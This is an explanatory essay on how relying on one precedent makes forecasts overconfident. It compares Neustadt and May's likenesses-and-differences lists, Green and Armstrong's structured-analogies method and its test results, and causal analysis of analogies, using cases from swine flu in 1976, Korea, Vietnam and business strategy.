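# Using Several Precedents Instead of One: Structured Analogies, Likenesses and Differences, and Considering the Opposite

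## Why can a single good comparison make people too confident?

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how one situation will turn out from how a similar one turned out before. Governments often do this. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites political scientists who found that analogies were behind a third of the testimony at the Senate hearing on the first American development-aid programme, and behind most of the decisions officials made early in the Vietnam War. The habit is sensible because past cases hold information about how people behave. It commonly goes wrong when someone finds one past case that fits, stops looking, and becomes more confident in the forecast than that case justifies.

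Green and Armstrong give the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved by relying on the record of Milford Haven, an oil port in Wales. Its officials considered Milford Haven the most comparable site and looked at no others. Stewart and Leschine pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. On 15 February 1996, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

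Green and Armstrong take the grounding as proof that the critics were right, though the criticism would have been just as good without it. Suppose that a port has a serious spill once in 25 years on average. It still has about a two-in-three chance of getting through its first ten years without one (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). A port four times as safe has about a 90% chance. A clean decade is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at the much safer port, so anyone who sees one learns very little about which kind of port it is. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises with rare accidents in general, and a second or third port with a longer history would have helped.

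The refinery at Eastport was the *target*, the present or future situation that somebody wants to forecast or has to make a decision about. Milford Haven was the *precedent*, a past case with a known outcome that people compare with the target. The *analogy* is the claim that the two are alike in ways that bear on the outcome. *Aptness* is how well the person using the comparison thinks it fits. The officials found Milford Haven very apt, but on a strict view it hardly qualified as a precedent, because nobody could yet read its safety record and so its outcome wasn't known.

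### Measuring overconfidence

Calling someone too confident requires a standard for how confident they should be. Psychologists use *calibration*. According to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), a person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion correct among all the answers they give a certain probability equals that probability.

Take a forecaster who makes ten forecasts, says 90% each time, and turns out to be right on seven. Good calibration would have meant about nine. Stated confidence exceeds the share of correct forecasts by 20 percentage points, and this excess is *overconfidence*. (Some forecasters give ranges instead, such as a lowest and highest plausible cost. There overconfidence means that the ranges miss the truth too often.)

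Ten forecasts are too few to show that someone is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% each time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, just by bad luck. Koriat and colleagues warn that calibration measures are very unstable when based on ten answers from one person, so they pooled the answers of all their participants. Calibration can't be calculated at all for a single decision like the one on Eastport. We can only ask whether people who reason that way tend to be overconfident across many cases.

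People are too confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions. Koriat and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people were right about 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure, and about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. In one set of studies, people were wrong on about one in five of the answers they called absolutely certain, and they were willing to stake money on that certainty.

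The *Brier score* measures both whether forecasts were right and whether the forecaster was suitably sure of them. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the forecast came true, 0 if it did not), so 0 is perfect and lower is better. The forecaster above scores 0.01 for each of the seven hits and 0.81 for each of the three misses, for an average of 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time.

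### How one precedent takes over

People can choose a precedent for reasons that have no bearing on the outcome. *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981) reports three small studies of this. In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical college players from written descriptions. Some descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, and those players received higher ratings. In the third, 42 political science undergraduates recommended ways to resolve an invented international crisis. The crisis had irrelevant similarities to various historical cases, and these influenced the students' recommendations.

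Gilovich found that an accidental resemblance was enough to change the judgements not only of students but also of coaches and sportswriters, who assess players for a living. This is the step before overconfidence, which his results cannot show because he measured ratings and recommendations, not stated probabilities.

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, offer an explanation of how coincidence can affect which past case people reason from. A person retrieves a case from memory, matches its elements to those of the target, draws inferences from the matches, and then checks the inferences against what is known about the target. Retrieval depends heavily on surface features. Matching depends more on causal structure, and people do it fairly well. With a past case in front of them, they can set aside resemblances that do not seem causally relevant.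 Someone can therefore make a careful, competent comparison with a case that came to mind by coincidence, because the care comes only after the case has been retrieved.

A comparison feels apt partly because it comes to mind easily. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, reports that people think an answer is sounder when it comes to mind easily, although ease is simple to manipulate and does not justify the belief. Coherence plausibly adds to this impression. In the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War, Spellman and Holyoak asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to say who everyone else was. Of the 42 students whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 21 matched George Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of World War II, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and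 the United States with Britain. The other eight mixed the two schemes. Most of the students therefore gave a coherent set of matches, but they reached two different sets from the same precedent.

Once people find a good comparison, they stop looking for others. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) describes two older studies of statesmen that support this. Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test whether it is relevant. Robert Jervis wrote in 1976 that they do not look at a variety of analogies before selecting one. Green and Armstrong suspect that people stop when they find an analogy that supports the forecast they already favour.

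Stopping early inflates confidence in two ways, the first of which concerns the evidence about the case at hand. Koriat and colleagues proposed that people rely on evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it, either while searching their memory or when reviewing what they have found. The correlations in their data suggested that confidence follows the amount and strength of the evidence *for* the chosen answer. If so, a good comparison carries a greater risk of overconfidence than a poor one, because it supplies more likenesses to count. Spellman adds that people who have settled on one story tend to devalue information that does not fit it, and even to misremember it.

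A single comparison can also make people too confident because it leaves out other cases. When an official compares Eastport with Milford Haven, each likeness feels like support. Yet a dozen other ports might have the same kind of coast and take the same kind of ship, and some of them might have bad records. A likeness that all these ports share gives no reason to expect Eastport to turn out like Milford Haven rather than like one of the others. The official would have to look at the other ports to find out which likenesses they share.

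Memory makes it easy to overlook other cases. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) models probability estimates as the product of selective recall, which accounts for why people overestimate an unlikely event when something cues it and neglect events that nothing cues. The case that comes to mind may also be unusual. *The least likely of times* (2005) describes three studies in which some participants recalled an instance of an event and others recalled an *atypical* instance. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about future events. The second group knew that their example was unusual and seem to have allowed for it. Forecasting one's own feelings is very different from forecasting oil spills, but the results suggest that people can discount a precedent once they know how typical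 it is of similar cases.

Looking for support can still expose errors, because, as Spellman points out, a search for confirming evidence often turns up the opposite. An analyst who suspects a country of developing every type of weapon of mass destruction may look for proof, find signs of biological research but nothing nuclear, and have to narrow the theory. An official listing similarities between Eastport and Milford Haven might likewise have found a difference. But this addresses only the first way in which confidence grows, not the second, because studying Milford Haven more closely won't turn up another port.

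Blair and colleagues tested whether analogies make people more confident. In three survey experiments with 4,444 American respondents, they varied whether a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy raised the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points compared with no analogy. This is a moderate effect. It was larger than the effect of an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but a historical analogy seems no more persuasive than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. Respondents were also judging a leader's choice rather than making their own forecasts. None of these experiments had people forecast from a single precedent, state a probability, and then wait for the outcome. The case that a single precedent causes overconfidence therefore combines separate claims, each with decent support.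 The evidence is stronger on why people stop searching early than on how much confidence stopping adds.

### Three remedies and two tests

Three remedies address different parts of this process. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who studied how American officials use history, advised writing separate lists of the *likenesses* and *differences* between precedent and target. In Green and Armstrong's *structured analogies*, experts list as many precedents as they can, rate how similar each is to the target, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule. *Consider the opposite* is an instruction to work out why one's current view could be wrong or how the opposite outcome could happen. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, widened it to any plausible alternative.

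A remedy can make forecasts more accurate, so that more of them come true, or it can improve calibration, so that the stated probabilities are closer to the share that come true. Koriat and colleagues separate these two effects using a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973, which splits the Brier score into three parts. The first depends only on the share of correct forecasts. The second is the squared gap between the stated probability and that share. The third improves the score when people give higher probabilities to the forecasts that come true, and it is zero for anyone who states the same probability every time. For the forecaster who said 90% and got seven right out of ten, the first part is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the second is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, which add up to the Brier score of 0.25.

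The table takes that forecaster as its starting point and changes one or both of the ingredients.

| | Right out of ten | Stated probability | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 7 | 90% | 20 points | 0.25 |
| Less confident, no more accurate | 7 | 70% | none | 0.21 |
| More accurate, equally confident | 8 | 90% | 10 points | 0.17 |
| More accurate and more confident | 8 | 99% | 19 points | 0.20 |

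The last row is the most worrying for any method that adds precedents. Extra cases may improve the forecast, but they may also seem independent when they are not. Spellman notes that people give too much weight to repeated information even when all of it comes from one source. If an official consulted five oil ports that all opened in the same decade and had short clean records, he would probably feel that he had been very thorough, even though all five had the same weakness as Milford Haven.

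Lowering confidence can also do harm. If a forecaster who says 90% is right nine times in ten, their Brier score is 0.09, and persuading them to say 70% instead worsens it to 0.13. Telling people to doubt themselves helps those who are overconfident, but it must leave everyone else's confidence roughly unchanged to count as better calibration rather than timidity.

Which kind of improvement matters more depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to approve a refinery mostly needs to get the yes-or-no answer right, but someone deciding how many tugs to keep on station or how much insurance to require needs to know the probability.

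## What did Neustadt and May advise people to do with an analogy?

Neustadt, a political scientist, and May, a historian, taught a course at Harvard for legislators, ambassadors and mid-career military officers. According to a review of their book in The New York Review of Books, they found that their students, though intelligent, knew surprisingly little history and yet used it constantly, usually to support decisions they already thought were right. Neustadt and May didn't expect them to stop. *Thinking in Time* (1986) describes a series of short exercises for officials to do before acting on a comparison with the past.

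### The steps

In the first exercise, officials leave out the past and sort their information about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. This makes them ask what the problem is before they ask what they can do quickly.

For each past case that comes to mind, they then list its likenesses to the present situation and its differences from it. There may be several cases. A walk-through of the method on The Good Men Project's website mentions that in 1950 President Truman recalled the Manchurian Incident of 1931–32, Italy's aggression against Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria. Each of these would get its own pair of lists. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) reduces the method to five questions, which cover the three headings of the first exercise and the two lists of the second.

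Neustadt and May also advised officials to find out how the problem arose. They borrowed a rule from Avram Goldberg, who ran a chain of grocery stores and asked his managers to tell him the story instead of the problem. The official draws a timeline from the earliest date that seems relevant and asks a reporter's questions about it: when, where, what, who, how and why. The Carter administration failed to do this in 1979, when it learned that the Soviet Union had a brigade of troops in Cuba. Officials didn't ask when the troops had come and presumed they had arrived recently, though the brigade had almost certainly been there since 1962. Senator Frank Church demanded the troops' withdrawal, and opponents of the SALT II arms treaty used the quarrel to discredit the treaty.

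Finally, officials test their presumptions by asking what new fact would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health who put it to a committee in 1976. They thought it brought out beliefs about cause and effect that people assume past experience has proved. They also wanted experts to state odds. When two experts give different odds, they have to explain why, and the official who must decide can hear their reasons.

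(The book has other exercises too. One is "placement", which means using a person's history to work out how they see the world. It deals with people rather than precedents.)

The lists are meant to slow people down when they have fixated on one precedent, and to reveal what they have presumed because of it. None of these steps produces a forecast. The items on the lists have no weights, and there is no rule for turning five likenesses and four differences into a probability, as there is in structured analogies.

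### Swine flu and the memory of 1918

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One of them died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three others had had swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what officials knew and believed over the following month, in enough detail for a reader to do the exercises as of 10 March, when CDC's advisory committee met to decide on a vaccine.

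Officials *knew* that thirteen soldiers had been ill with swine flu and that one of them had died. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it, but that figure is uncertain. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at more than 200, and David Sencer was the director of the CDC at the time. It was *unclear* whether the virus would spread further or how deadly it was, which no laboratory test could measure.

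They *presumed* a good deal. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever the surface proteins of the flu virus change as much as they had here, and many thought such a change was likely about once a decade. Neither of two theories about timing implied a pandemic in 1976. Edwin Kilbourne, a respected flu specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1979. The two doctors who proposed that old strains return in turn expected a swine-like virus between about 1985 and 1991.

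The precedent on people's minds was the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. The likenesses were these:

- The Fort Dix virus was of the swine type, which experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic.
- It had passed from person to person, probably to hundreds of people.
- Most of the population had no immunity to it. Recent flu gave no protection, and nobody under 50 had antibodies from an earlier swine flu.
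- It had infected young men in uniform, who died in large numbers in 1918.

And these were the differences:

- Only one man had died, and he had gone on a hike while he was ill.
- Investigators had found no other human-to-human cases in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad, and the flu season was nearly over.
- Even at Fort Dix, all the new cases of flu came from the ordinary strain of the time.
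- Many of the victims of 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could now treat with antibiotics.
- Manufacturers could make a vaccine.

The likenesses mostly concern the type of virus and whether it could spread, while the differences concern how far it had spread and how many people it had killed. Someone looking at the two lists would probably have noticed that "another 1918" combined a forecast about spread with one about severity, and that the evidence for severity was weak. The type of virus alone gave little reason to expect millions of deaths, because experts believed that a swine-type virus had caused most human flu throughout the 1920s, without a repeat of 1918.

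The low number of deaths was evidence about severity. If a virus as deadly as the one in 1918 killed 2% of the people who caught it, the chance of at most one death would be about 0.05% among 500 infected soldiers and about 9% among 200. Antibiotics would raise both chances, and the 1918 flu had begun with a milder wave in the spring, so the low number of deaths couldn't have ruled out a deadly virus. Making the lists wouldn't have produced this calculation, but it might have led someone to ask how many soldiers had really caught the virus, which greatly affects the result.

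The obvious alternatives to 1918 as a precedent were the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Both followed a large change in the virus's surface proteins, neither was as virulent as 1918, and in both the vaccine reached Americans too late. Comparing Fort Dix with them would have made a catastrophe look less likely and an early start on the vaccine look more sensible. It wouldn't have weakened the assumption that a pandemic was coming, because all three precedents were pandemics. Nobody had in mind a case in which a new virus infected some people and then died out, though such outbreaks may well have happened without anyone reporting them.

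On 10 March, Alexander asked the committee whether it would make a difference if every case was mild, or if nobody outside Fort Dix caught the virus. He got no answer. He also suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic was clearly under way. *Reflections*, a later chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, favours something similar. Manufacturing had to start quickly because the vaccine grows in eggs, and the makers needed new supplies. Vaccinating the whole country was much less urgent and could have waited for a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer put both decisions into one memorandum with a two-week deadline.

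It is hard to say whether anyone was overconfident. Almost everybody except Kilbourne told Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not, but nobody gave the decision-makers a numerical probability. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give one. The memory of 1918 seems to have had its effect more by making a pandemic look so terrible that its probability hardly mattered than by making it look likely. One expert, Stallones, explained the committee's logic with a four-cell table showing the outcomes with and without a pandemic, and with and without a vaccination programme. Avoidable harm occurred only when there was a pandemic and no programme.

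That reasoning assumes that vaccination itself is harmless. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials halted the programme in December. By then, according to History News Network, there were reports that 500 vaccinated people had developed a paralysing nerve disease and that more than 30 had died.

The lists would probably have changed the programme rather than stopped it. *Reflections* concedes that officials, with 1918 in mind as well as 1957 and 1968, would presumably have gone ahead with some response anyway. The lists could have changed its size and timing.

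### Korea and the 1930s

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman saw a repeat of the aggression of Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese, and none of his advisers asked whether the comparison held. Not long before, his National Security Council had endorsed the Joint Chiefs' view that using American force in Korea would be ill-advised. Neustadt and May still approve of his decision to send troops, but they criticize what he did next.

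The likeness was that an aggressor had crossed a border and might go on to cross others if nobody resisted. In the 1930s the League of Nations had failed to drive the invaders out and restore the borders. So the precedent, if it was a good one, supported pushing the North Koreans back to where they started. Truman went on into North Korea, and China entered the war and pushed the Americans back to the 38th parallel. A written list would have made it obvious that going into North Korea went well beyond what Truman thought the League should have done.

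Truman might have advanced even if he had listed the differences, because listing them would not have removed his other motives. The New York Review of Books also attributes the advance to the exhilaration of winning and to his wish to show the Republicans that Democrats could roll back communism.

### Do the lists work?

Nobody seems to have tested the lists in a controlled trial, though it wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could describe a situation to a few hundred people, have a random half write the lists, ask everyone for a probability, and compare the Brier scores once the outcome was known. Without a trial like this, there is no measurement of whether the lists make forecasts more accurate or better calibrated.

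The evidence in *Thinking in Time* consists of cases that Neustadt and May chose knowing how they had ended. They include failures, such as the Bay of Pigs and the swine flu programme, and successes, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put off an air strike and looked into the history of the issue. These cases show that people can follow the steps and often skip them, but not how often someone who followed them would still have gone wrong. The difference that mattered is also much easier to pick out once the outcome is known. An official listing differences beforehand may have a dozen and no idea which to worry about.

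A list of differences might lower confidence, but on Koriat and colleagues' account, a long list of likenesses might raise it by more.

The American decisions on Vietnam in 1965 are an awkward case for the method, because McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, did list likenesses and differences. He sent President Johnson a nine-page memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful analogy, and he found almost no likenesses and many differences. France had fought to keep a colony, while the United States was backing an independent country. France had half a million troops in a major war, and the American commitment was small. The French government was unstable and its war unpopular, whereas American voters had just returned Johnson's administration to power by a huge margin.

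Most of these were fair descriptions of 1965, but Bundy used the comparison to dismiss an inconvenient precedent. The size of the American commitment depended on the decision Johnson was about to make, and after a few years of casualties, public support would too. Neustadt and May thought Bundy should have compared the United States with the France of 1950 or 1951, before its heavy losses, and then asked how likely America was, by 1968, to resemble the France of 1954.

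Others did raise the right objections, but they had little influence on Johnson. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey warned him in February 1965 that opposition at home would grow steadily if the war escalated. George Ball, an undersecretary of state, disagreed with him about the lesson of Korea. Johnson thought it was to stand firm and not be afraid of using force, while Ball thought it was not to fight a long, limited war.

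Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies these decisions. The policymakers took the Korean War as a reason to escalate gradually and the Munich agreement of 1938 as a reason not to appease. They gave less weight to the warning from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong's explanation is that people generally choose precedents for surface similarities, then hold on to them and ignore evidence against them. He concludes that these biases are so ingrained that they limit how far anyone can improve the use of analogies.

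This suggests that pointing out differences is not enough. It is weaker evidence against Neustadt and May's full procedure, because the people pointing out the differences were opponents whom the president could dismiss. Nobody made the supporters of escalation write down for themselves how Vietnam differed from Korea. People may take a difference more seriously when they have found it themselves, but we can't tell from the Vietnam record.

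Defenders of the method reply that officials will use analogies whatever anyone advises, so it makes sense to help them do it better. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* adds that an analogy gets harder to defend once someone spells it out. Calling the war in Ukraine another Munich is easier than arguing that the differences don't matter, when one of them is that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. The article also recommends using a wider range of precedents, and the political scientist Alexander George likewise calls it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case. This is a good argument for trying the lists, which take little effort, but it isn't evidence that they work.

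### Asking why the precedent turned out as it did

Listing likenesses and differences doesn't show which ones matter. Counting them doesn't help, because any two cases share countless features and differ in countless others. Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, illustrate the problem with an old philosophical example. The Earth and the Moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. From this one likeness and one difference, most people firmly conclude that the Moon has no life, because they believe that life needs an atmosphere. That causal belief, which appears on neither list, leads them to give the difference more weight than the likeness.

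Their procedure, designed for business strategy, therefore starts from the outcome. A strategist picks a precedent with the outcome in question and checks that it really occurred. The strategist then explains why by stating the conditions that together produced it, and only after that looks for a counterpart to each condition in the target. If one is missing, the analogy fails unless something else in the target can have the same effect. Finally, the strategist checks whether any difference between the precedent and the target would break the causal chain.

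Carroll and Sørensen apply this to Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, whose founders pitched it to investors as "Tripadvisor for jobs". They list six likenesses, such as free access and reviews written by users, and three differences. One difference is that tourists happily describe a bad hotel in public, while employees are reluctant to describe a bad employer. Whether this matters depends on why Tripadvisor succeeded. Suppose it became popular because many travellers wrote reviews for free, which made the reviews cheap and believable. Glassdoor could plausibly do the same, since most people have had a job, but employees' reluctance to write reviews would then be a real threat to it.

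The analogy is more doubtful if the question is how Tripadvisor makes money. Hotels and travel agents bid against each other to advertise to people searching for a room. Employers aren't usually selling anything to Glassdoor's users, and job openings are rarer and less uniform than hotel rooms, so an auction might not work as well. The same two companies can make a good analogy for one outcome and a doubtful one for another. Two lists headed "likenesses" and "differences" wouldn't show this unless the writer first said which outcome they were about.

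Asking about causes can also uncover misunderstandings. Levitt (2025), in *Tapping Into the Incomparable Power of a Good Analogy*, describes Australian executives discussing whether the dog-walking company Rover was "the Uber of dog-walking". They had never heard of Rover and assumed that it sent a walker on demand, as Uber sends a car. Rover's customers actually booked in advance, and the companies were alike in that both offered gig work. But a good precedent may look nothing like the target. A manager at a ride-hailing company wanted to know why one firm tended to dominate wheelchair-accessible transport in most cities, and found the answer by thinking about a Mexican cement company. Both businesses need expensive specialised equipment that can serve only a limited market, so whoever invests first tends to remain dominant.

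At the CDC in 1976, the equivalent question would have been what made the 1918 flu so deadly. Part of the answer was bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics had since made less deadly. The rest depended on the virulence of the virus, and nobody could test the Fort Dix virus for that. So none of the likenesses on the list was a known cause of the death toll that everyone feared, and this weakens the precedent more than the five differences do.

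The procedure has weaknesses. It requires knowing why the precedent turned out as it did, which Carroll and Sørensen admit is hard even for well-known companies. They support the procedure with worked examples, not a trial. A strategist who picks a precedent because it had the hoped-for outcome is also already leaning towards that outcome. Carroll and Sørensen suggest having separate teams develop different analogies for the same problem, and repeating the exercise with a company that failed. If Glassdoor matches a failed website as well as it matches Tripadvisor, its likeness to Tripadvisor is no reason to expect success. They present the comparison with a failed company as an interesting follow-up, but it should probably come first if the aim is to forecast rather than persuade.

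## How does the structured-analogies method work, and how accurate was it in its first test?

In structured analogies, experts list likenesses and differences much as Neustadt and May advised, but an administrator makes the forecast. Green and Armstrong divided the work this way because they thought experts know useful things about past cases but aren't reliable at processing complex information.

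Green and Armstrong searched databases and wrote to several hundred forecasting and decision researchers, but found only one relevant study. In it, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 123 people how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic, but people who had thought about similar situations were less so, and were twice as likely to finish ahead of their own estimate. In a 1993 marketing study, forecasts of promotional sales based on past cases were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. Neither study offered a tested way to collect and rate precedents for a conflict, so Green and Armstrong started with a simple method.

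### The five steps

1. The administrator describes the target accurately and briefly, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases. If possible, the description comes with a list of outcomes to choose from.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five, and the right number depends on how much the experts know, how far their answers differ and how important the forecast is.
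3. Each expert describes as many precedents as possible, without considering yet how similar they are to the target.
4. For each precedent, the expert lists likenesses and differences, rates its overall similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome of the target that is closest to what happened in the precedent.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule. Green and Armstrong's rule takes the precedent that the expert rated highest and forecasts its outcome. If two precedents tie, the forecast is the outcome that has more support among all the precedents the expert listed.

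Experts write down every case they can think of before they judge any of them, which should keep them from stopping at the first one that fits. The likenesses and differences they list can change the forecast only by changing the rating, which is roughly a numerical measure of how apt the expert thinks the case is.

The rule also bases each expert's forecast on only one precedent, except to break ties, even if the expert lists five. So the method makes experts search more widely for precedents, but it doesn't replace a single precedent with several.

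### One questionnaire, worked through

One of the conflicts in the test was a hostile takeover bid between two American telephone companies, disguised as Expander and Localville. In August 2001, Localville's board rejected Expander's offer of $43 a share, which was more than 40% above the market price. Localville had earlier tried to sell Expander just its mobile business, and Expander had refused. The experts had to choose between four outcomes:

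- A: the bid fails completely.
- B: Expander buys only the mobile business.
- C: the takeover succeeds at or close to $43 a share.
- D: the takeover succeeds at a substantially higher price.

Green and Armstrong reproduce a questionnaire completed by an expert with more than 20 years' experience of managing conflicts. The expert spent an hour on the task, discussed it with two people and listed three precedents, all known first-hand or through family. The last column below shows each rating divided by the total of the three (8 + 4 + 3 = 15).

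| Precedent | Expert's comparison with the target | Rating | Outcome | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | Same issue, different industry | 8 | C | 8/15 = 53% |
| Merger of government agencies | Also a takeover, but ordered by government | 4 | D | 4/15 = 27% |
| Merger of facilities | Also combined similar operations | 3 | B | 3/15 = 20% |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the forecast under the main rule is C, which the expert also chose. An administrator who weighted the precedents by similarity would instead assign probabilities of 53% to C, 27% to D, 20% to B and 0% to A.

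*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) identifies the real companies as Alltel and CenturyTel. In March 2002 they agreed that Alltel would buy only the mobile business, for $1.65 billion. That was outcome B, so the rule gave the wrong forecast. The expert had rated the precedent with the right outcome as the least similar. Similarity weighting would also have favoured C, but with a smaller error. The Brier score uses the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, which is 1 for a forecaster who is certain of C and 0.28 for one who gives it 53%.

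These shares aren't probabilities, though. A precedent rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one rated 4 to turn out like the target. Outcome A has a share of zero only because the expert listed no failed takeover, and people who know takeovers from personal experience probably know mostly the ones that went through. Experts can also match outcomes loosely. Government agencies have no share price, so it's hard to see how merging them resembles a takeover at a substantial premium. Green and Armstrong suggest that future studies test how much accuracy would improve if someone checked well-documented precedents and corrected errors like this.

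### The test

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts. For each one, they gave experts a description of up to two pages and three to six possible outcomes. They disguised seven of the conflicts, but the description of the eighth, a dispute over players' pay, named the National Football League and gave the year as 1982. Green and Armstrong removed the eight responses in which experts correctly identified the conflict.

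They recruited by e-mail, mostly through the mailing lists of researchers in conflict management, employment relations, forecasting and international relations. Only about 1% of the people they wrote to took part, which gave them 66 experts. They asked some for *unaided judgement*, a forecast made without instructions on method, and others for structured analogies. They also asked some people in each group to discuss the problem with colleagues.

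Five people who knew what had happened rated how useful each possible outcome would have been as a forecast. The outcome with the highest median rating counted as correct. Green describes the agreement between these raters as modest. For the nurses' dispute, the water dispute and the personal grievance, most raters thought that none of the options entirely matched the real decision. One objected that "compromise", the option Green considered correct for the nurses' dispute, was vague. These problems make the scores less precise, but they probably don't favour either method.

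The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "Chance" is how often someone would be right by picking an outcome at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
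| Football players demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee contesting the grading of her job | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Manufacturer deciding how many new plants to buy | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Appliance maker proposing to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Two countries close to war over a river | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
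| **Average across conflicts** | **28** | **32 (106)** | **46 (97)** |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. On average, they were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided judgement. These details come from the 2004 working paper, and the version Green and Armstrong published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2007 has the same headline figures. At an earlier stage of the study, reported in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), the figure for structured analogies was 45%.

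Green and Armstrong also express the gain as a reduction in error, where error is the percentage of forecasts that were wrong. If the comparison method is right A% of the time and the new method B%, the reduction is

((100 − A) − (100 − B)) / (100 − A) × 100.

Unaided judgement was wrong 68% of the time and structured analogies 54%, a difference of 14 points. Dividing 14 by 68 gives the reported 21% reduction in error. The study uses the same formula to compare methods with chance, because a random guess is more likely to be right when there are three possible outcomes than when there are six. Chance was wrong 72% of the time, so structured analogies reduced error by 18/72, or 25%, relative to chance. Because the reduction depends on the baseline, the baseline needs to be stated with it.

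The river dispute is perhaps the best illustration of why precedents might help. In 1975, Iraq and Syria moved troops to their border, and Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam. The possible outcomes were that Syria would release more water, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Iraq would declare war. Syria released the water, as half of the unaided forecasts and 11 of the 12 based on precedents had predicted. The description of the dispute is full of accusations, arrests and military preparations, and an expert who recalls similar crises may remember how many of them ended without a war.

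Structured analogies were less accurate than unaided judgement in the nurses' dispute. The nurses wanted 7%, their employer offered 5%, and they compromised. Someone with no method would probably guess a compromise anyway, and recalling disputes in which one side won could only lead them away from it. But the difference was small, and structured analogies would have beaten unaided judgement if three more of their 14 forecasts had been right.

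### How strong is the evidence that the method worked?

Most of the gain comes from two of the eight conflicts. Structured analogies beat unaided judgement by 42 points in the river dispute and 39 in the football dispute, but by an average of about 5 points in the other six. With so few conflicts, a different selection could easily have given a much larger or smaller gain. The 5-point figure isn't a better estimate than the 14-point average across all eight, though, because leaving out the two best results makes any method look worse.

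Green and Armstrong used a permutation test to check whether the gain could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, each of the eight differences in the table could just as well have gone the other way. Of the 2^8, or 256, possible combinations of directions, 11 give structured analogies an advantage at least as large as the observed one, so P = 11/256, or 0.04.

This is a one-tailed test, which counts only results that favour structured analogies. That is defensible, because Green and Armstrong had predicted that direction and chosen their rule before testing the method's accuracy. But precedents can also mislead people, as the Eastport case shows. A two-tailed test, which allows for that possibility by counting large differences in both directions, gives a P of about 0.09. The result is encouraging, but a difference this large would not be very surprising even if the methods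 were equally accurate.

A bigger problem is that Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They first sent out equal numbers of each version of the questionnaire, but few people responded to the versions that took more work, so most of their later appeals asked for structured analogies with collaboration. They argue that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted people for their expertise, not as a sample of a larger population. That justifies choosing experts, but the two groups could still differ, because people who complete a longer questionnaire may be more careful, or more interested in the conflict, than people who complete a short one.

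Extra effort alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Green gave the same eight conflicts to game theorists, and those who spent at least 40 minutes were right 30% of the time, compared with 34% for those who spent less. But the two groups may have differed in ways other than time spent.

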